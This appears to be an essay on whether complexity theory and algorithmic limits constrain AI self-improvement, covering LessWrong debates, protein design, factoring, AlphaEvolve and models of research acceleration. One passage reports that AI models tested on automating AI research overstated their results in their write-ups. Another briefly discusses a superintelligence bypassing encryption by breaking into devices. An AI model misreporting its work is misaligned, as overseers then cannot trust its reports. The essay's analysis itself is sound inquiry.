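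Others pointed out that a real protein only has to settle into a stable shape, whereas the NP-hard problem is to find the shape with the lowest energy. Soap films behave similarly. A film stretched between pegs often forms the shortest network connecting them, called a Steiner tree, and two professors had once argued from this that P = NP. Aaronson replied that with more pegs the film can get stuck in a longer network, just as a rock can rest in a mountain crevice without reaching the valley. Proteins can get stuck too, as in prion diseases, where a misfolded protein causes others to misfold.

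Yudkowsky was wrong about the definition, but his argument about the search was better. If protein design were like breaking a well-made code, changing one amino acid would scramble the whole protein, and evolution could never have improved proteins by small mutations. Evolution did improve them that way, so the possible designs must have a good deal of regularity. This is the same objection cousin_it made using the example of a chess player.

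His critics' best answer was that designing a protein may be harder than folding one. In nature a given chain simply folds, but an AI would have to find a chain that folds into a particular shape. Another participant suggested that a designer also has an advantage, because it can use only proteins that fold very reliably, even if it can't predict how others fold.

Progress since then has supported Yudkowsky and that last participant. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures and from the ways related proteins vary across species. It does less well on proteins with few known relatives, where it has fewer regularities to use.

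Protein design has also advanced. BindCraft, a program published in 2025, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, and 10% to 100% of its designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. By 2026, predicting protein structures and designing proteins that attach to a target were both routine. Designing a protein to do any chosen job is still much harder, and this progress doesn't change the 1990s proofs that simplified models of folding are NP-complete.

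### Gwern's essay and its critics

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* brings many of these objections together. It breaks the complexity argument into steps: most tasks an intelligent agent faces are in hard classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, gains only slightly more from them, and never builds up much of a lead. Gwern disputes every step. Besides exploiting easy instances and accepting approximate answers, an AI can change the problem. For example, a robot that navigates poorly can still work in a warehouse if someone paints lines on the floor.

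Much of Gwern's essay answers the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that designing an intelligence probably gets disproportionately harder the more intelligent it is. Naam wrote that if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that this makes no sense, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor just as intelligent.

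Under a consistent version of Naam's rule, suppose a team of ability 1 takes ten years to build an AI of ability 2. In the next ten years, that AI can build one of ability 2.83, which can build one of 3.36 in the ten years after that, and the series levels off at 4. Gwern points out that such ceilings come from fixing the amount of computation in each round. If each AI instead takes as long as it needs to double its ability, the next doublings take 20, 40 and 80 years. Ability then rises without limit, but its growth never speeds up. This would be enough for JoshuaZ, who was arguing only against FOOM. If difficulty grew in proportion to ability, however, every doubling would take ten years, and progress would be exponential. We can't use complexity theory to determine which rule is right, because nobody knows how to translate an AI's ability into the length of an input.

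Gwern's list of ways around complexity limits also weakens JoshuaZ's argument less than it weakens Naam's more general pessimism. Buying more computers doesn't help an AI that improves only its software. Winning at Go or in the stock market by a small margin may bring great rewards, but it doesn't make the AI's next version easier to design.

A reader who studied complexity theory gave Gwern the most substantial reply. This critic accepted the points about constants and typical instances, but said that many problems are hard in practice and also have theoretical reasons for being hard. The critic's examples were problems involving chaotic systems and working out who wins from a randomly chosen Go position, which might be beyond a quantum computer the size of the galaxy. Like Christiano, the critic accepted that an AI could win at Go without solving that problem, but thought it a mistake to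 treat a superintelligence as omnipotent, since well-designed encryption, for example, might keep it out.

Gwern answered that an AI could control a chaotic system instead of predicting it, and could bypass encryption by breaking into the device at either end. The critic replied that people would then at least know what to guard. Commenters on LessWrong added that a problem's complexity class is a decent first guide to how hard it is in practice. For example, sorting a list is easy in both theory and practice, while simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer is hard in both.

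The same critic also came closest to JoshuaZ's conclusion, suggesting that if people needed fifty years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, designing intelligence might be so hard that the AI would need another hundred years to make itself twice as good, even with far more computing power. This would require the search for better learning methods to be more like the Go position or the scrambled labels than like pla85900. Nobody has proved that it is, and researchers have so far made steady progress through partial successes, which the scrambled labels don't allow.

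## How much room is left for better software?

JoshuaZ's second argument doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. In the *What To Do* discussion of April 2011, he pointed out that an AI would also want to speed up many routines that are already easy, and that the known algorithms for several of them are close to the best possible. Rewriting those routines would gain very little, however clever the programmer. His main examples were finding greatest common divisors, multiplying whole numbers and calculating determinants.

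### Three everyday routines

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's method, which is more than 2,000 years old, divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over. Dividing 1,649 by 34 leaves 17, and 17 divides 34 exactly, so the answer is 17. For numbers with n digits, this takes about n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage found a method that takes about n(log n)² steps when combined with the best way of multiplying. Any method needs about n steps just to read the digits, so for million-digit numbers Schönhage's method could be improved by at most a factor of about 400, ignoring constants. JoshuaZ was right that there isn't much left to gain here, although he noted that nobody knew whether many processors could share the work efficiently.

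The school method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which also takes n² steps. JoshuaZ cited methods based on the fast Fourier transform, which converts each number into a list of values, multiplies the two lists item by item, and converts the result back. In 2011 the best of these took slightly more than n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced this to n log n in 2019, but their method is faster than earlier ones only for numbers far too long to write down.

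JoshuaZ correctly said that explicit lower bounds exist for the Fourier transform, but the proofs cover only restricted kinds of calculation, and multiplication doesn't have to use the transform. Most experts expect n log n to be the limit for multiplication, but nobody has proved that a general-purpose computer needs more than about n steps.

A determinant is a number calculated from a square table of numbers, called a matrix. It shows whether a set of simultaneous equations has exactly one solution. Calculating a determinant is about as hard as multiplying two matrices, and the textbook method for either takes about n³ steps for a matrix with n rows. JoshuaZ cited an exponent slightly below 2.4 instead of 3, from a method that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990.

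| Routine | What JoshuaZ cited in 2011 | Best method found by 2025 | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor of two n-digit numbers | "near optimal", with no figure | n(log n)² | n |
| Product of two n-digit numbers | Fourier methods, slightly above n log n | n log n | n |
| Determinant of a matrix with n rows | slightly below n^2.4 | n^2.3713 | n² |

All the proved minimums in the table come from the need to read the input. For determinants, that leaves a lot of room. Nobody uses the methods with the lowest exponents in practice, so the exponent's fall of only about 0.004 in 35 years doesn't show that practical software is near its limit. JoshuaZ knew these methods were impractical, and guessed that Coppersmith and Winograd's becomes useful only at around a billion rows. Real programs mostly take n³ steps, or about n^2.81 with a method from 1969. For a matrix with 10,000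 rows, n³ is 10,000 times the minimum of n², and nobody knows how much of that gap a practical method could close. Matrix multiplication also matters much more to AI than the other two routines, because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices.

JoshuaZ said that linear programming also has nearly optimal algorithms, though he added that the case was more complicated. Linear programming finds the best plan when every cost and limit is proportional to the amounts involved, such as the most profitable mix of products from a limited stock of materials. A US government report's finding counts against this example. *Progress In Algorithms Beats Moore's Law*, a post by Relic of the Future on the technology site Slashdot, relayed the report's finding that over 15 years, better hardware had made calculations about 1,000 times faster and better algorithms had made them over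 43,000 times faster.

The 43,000 comes from a single production-planning problem solved by linear programming. In 1988 it would have taken 82 years, and in 2003 it took about a minute. The government report also credited algorithms with a 30,000-fold gain between 1991 and 2008 on mixed integer programming, an NP-hard problem in which some of the amounts have to be whole numbers. An optimisation expert picked these favourable examples, so we can't judge from them how fast software improves in general. But someone using JoshuaZ's arguments in 1988 would have expected far less improvement on both problems.

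He also infers too much about whole programs from the limits on individual routines. Even if no one can multiply matrices any faster, a programmer can find a way to multiply fewer of them. Many language models now use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each word passes through only a small part of the network, so the computer skips most of the multiplications. The lower bounds in the table don't apply to savings of this kind.

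### Skills far from any known limit

JoshuaZ's most persistent critic in the April 2011 discussion was apparently Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher. Shulman accepted that some algorithms are near their limits, but saw no reason to think this was true for most problems, weighted by practical importance. At the time, people could do a vast range of things that no computer could, so AI could improve a great deal without beating any algorithm that was already near-optimal.

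JoshuaZ agreed with much of this. He said P had turned out to contain more problems than people used to expect, and that few researchers in the early 1970s would have guessed that testing for primes was one of them. He also doubted that human mental algorithms are close to optimal, citing Dunbar's number, the supposed limit of about 150 on how many stable relationships a person can maintain. But he thought most such mental skills were irrelevant to self-improvement, because recognising faces faster than people do would not make an AI better at redesigning itself.

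That is a fair answer about faces, but not about research, which is the human skill a self-improving AI needs most. If people are far from optimal at inventing algorithms, an AI could become much better at it.

Tim Tyler, another participant, thought the central technical problem of machine intelligence was inductive inference, and estimated that the brain spends about 80% of its resources on it. He measured progress by the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. Compression tests prediction because a program that can guess the next letter can give likely letters short codes. Tyler thought a perfect compressor would beat the champion of the day by only about 25%, but he warned against concluding that programs were nearly perfect. He compared this to Go, where a perfect player was thought to be only two ranks above the best humans, and said the gap would look much larger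 on a bigger board.

JoshuaZ replied that a good prediction is useless if it takes too long to compute, and later added that many forms of induction are NP-hard. Programs in 2011 were not near the limit, and neither point shows that they were. The contest champion at the time compressed its file to about 16% of the original size. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model called Chinchilla to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3%. Chinchilla would have lost the contest, because the rules count the size of the program and the model is far bigger than the file. Its training data probably also included much of Wikipedia. Still, it predicted text much better than the old champion, using both better software and far more hardware.

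An exasperated Vladimir Nesov compared complexity limits to the far-off limits of physics. In the discussion of *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, he added that complexity limits would matter only if we had a specific reason to think no algorithm could show superintelligent competence in the real world, and that nobody understands intelligence well enough to give such a reason.

JoshuaZ answers that software would reach the limits implied by conjectures such as the exponential time hypothesis much sooner than it would reach physical limits, but this doesn't show that those limits are anywhere near human ability. Forty more years of Koomey's law would multiply the computing done per unit of energy by about 100 million. A limit a thousand times tighter would still allow a 100,000-fold gain, enough to put an AI far ahead of any human.

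### Factoring, from RSA-129 to RSA-896

Shulman had also argued that an AI might match the whole history of AI research in hours or weeks, because the field was then about half a million hours old and computer elements can work a million times faster than people. JoshuaZ replied that all this thinking might achieve very little. For example, after thousands of hours of extra work on factoring, the AI might have only a difficult proof that sieves, today's methods, are about as good as any.

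In the "Curve of Capability" discussion, he had used factoring to make the opposite point, citing the number RSA-129. It appeared as a challenge in 1977, and volunteers factored it in 1994, seventeen years later, though JoshuaZ wrote that this took "only a few years". Dividing by every possible factor would have taken up to about 10⁶⁴ divisions. The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981 and which takes roughly 10¹⁸ steps for a number that size.

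The sieve looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target. If the target is 1,649, dividing 41² by it leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. This means that 1,649 divides 114² − 80², or (114 − 80) × (114 + 80). The greatest common divisor of 1,649 and 34 is 17, as we saw above, and 1,649 is 17 × 97. For a large target, nearly all the work goes into finding enough squares whose remainders have only small prime factors, because those remainders combine easily into a square.

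The number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990, uses a more sophisticated way to find suitable remainders. The exponent in its running time grows roughly with the cube root of the number of digits, while the quadratic sieve's grows with the square root. No method for ordinary computers has improved on that cube root in more than thirty years. JoshuaZ's suggestion about the sieves has therefore held up so far, but no one has proved that factoring is hard, and it could even be in P. A large enough quantum computer could factor in polynomial time with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

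*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reported two new factoring records. RSA-896 is named for its length in binary and has 270 decimal digits, ten more than RSA-260. The previous record, RSA-250, was factored in 2020 with the number field sieve, using about 2,700 years of processor time. By the standard formula, the same sieve needs about seven times as much work for RSA-896 as for RSA-250. That is some 18,000 years of processor time, or about nine weeks on 100,000 processor cores.

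The record therefore probably came from better engineering of the known sieve rather than a new algorithm. An algorithm with a slower growth rate should have made it possible to factor much longer numbers too. Many websites still rely on 617-digit numbers, which would take the number field sieve roughly 200 billion times as much work as RSA-250. If an AI factored one of those on ordinary computers, JoshuaZ's suggestion would be wrong. The RSA-896 result is what we'd expect if he was right about the algorithm and there was still plenty to gain from running it better.

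### What AI has gained from old code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a more direct test of what AI can gain by rewriting software. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the models then build on the best versions. The method works only where a computer can do the scoring, as it can for most of JoshuaZ's examples.

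AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice, so the saving is about 2%. Larger matrices can be split into blocks and the new method applied repeatedly, which increases the saving to about 12% for 4,096×4,096 matrices. This was the first improvement in 56 years, and its small size gives some support to JoshuaZ's argument.

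The practical gains were also modest. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used to train Google's Gemini models, which made that code 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres by leaving fewer machines with spare memory but no spare processors, or the reverse. In chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily.

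These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale. They also form a small loop of self-improvement, since Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. But if each improvement cuts training time by 1%, it would take 69 of them to halve it, and each would probably be harder to find than the last.

AI agents did better on SAT solvers, the programs that solve satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Cunxi Yu and colleagues at Nvidia described agents that rewrite whole solvers containing tens of thousands of lines of code. The agents started from solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition, tested their changes on that year's problems, and threw out versions that gave wrong answers. The resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition on the 2025 problems.

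Experts had spent decades improving programs for SAT, which JoshuaZ's first argument treats as the standard example of a hard problem, and the agents still found improvements. Running time on the worst instances presumably still grows at the same rate. The agents also revised their own rules for making changes, which is a limited kind of self-improvement, but the language models behind them stayed the same, and a better SAT solver doesn't make a language model better at writing SAT solvers.

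### Progress in training language models

Software-only self-improvement depends most on how much better the methods for training AI can get. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI analyzed more than 200 results for language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, training became about 22,000 times more efficient.

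Training methods improved by a factor of 22,000 in eleven years, so they weren't near their limit in 2012. If JoshuaZ had looked at them then instead of at determinants, he would have found no theorem suggesting they were near their limit, and there is still no such theorem.

However, a later study gives some unexpected support to his narrower claim about fixed hardware. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT removed known improvements from small models one at a time to measure how much each contributed. These improvements accounted for less than a factor of 10, and the team estimated that untested ones would add less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation.

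So most of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency was available only to people who were also buying far more hardware. At the small scale of 2012, the same ideas would have made training less than 100 times more efficient. An AI that couldn't add hardware might improve its software much more slowly than the historical trend suggests. This conclusion is very like JoshuaZ's, though the reasoning doesn't involve NP-hard problems.

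### Can AI do the research?

An AI also has to find the improvements that exist. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. Complexity theory can't explain the failure, because the human method proves that there was room for improvement.

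AI is more useful for the smaller pieces of research. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. People still do the rest, so even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly, research would go less than twice as fast.

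Suppose AI systems eventually do all of it. As with Naam's rule, whether progress then speeds up depends on how the difficulty of each improvement compares with the extra ability it brings. In the discussion of *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, the user DanielLC described this with a feedback constant, the amount of extra intelligence an AI can design for each extra point it has. If each extra IQ point lets the AI gain only another half a point, the total gain never exceeds twice the first one. If the constant is above one, the gains keep growing. Another user, antigonus, warned against a common mistake. An AI with an IQ of 180 may be much better than people at building one with an IQ of 190, and still take longer than people took to build the first.

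Economists and forecasters now use a similar number, usually called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AI does the research on fixed hardware, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers it can run. With r at 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 89% as long. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used 1.2 as their central estimate in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that such a process would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

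Even the accelerating case isn't necessarily a FOOM. If each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, all the doublings together take about nine times as long as the first. For them to fit within four weeks, the first would have to take about three days, compared with the eight months that Ho and colleagues measured for human researchers.

The calculation also assumes that research needs only researchers. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and on fixed hardware a million AI researchers would have to share the same computers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how much this matters, using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, extra researchers could largely make up for scarce computing power. But when they accounted for the need for useful experiments to grow along with the largest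 models, extra researchers achieved very little without extra computers.

The data cover only four companies, so they can't show which model is right. The second model seems closer to how the work is done, since an idea that helps a small AI system often fails on a large one. It also fits what Gundlach and colleagues found about the transformer, whose full value nobody could have measured on 2012 hardware. An AI could partly avoid this problem by choosing its experiments better or learning more from small ones, but nobody has yet measured how much that would help.
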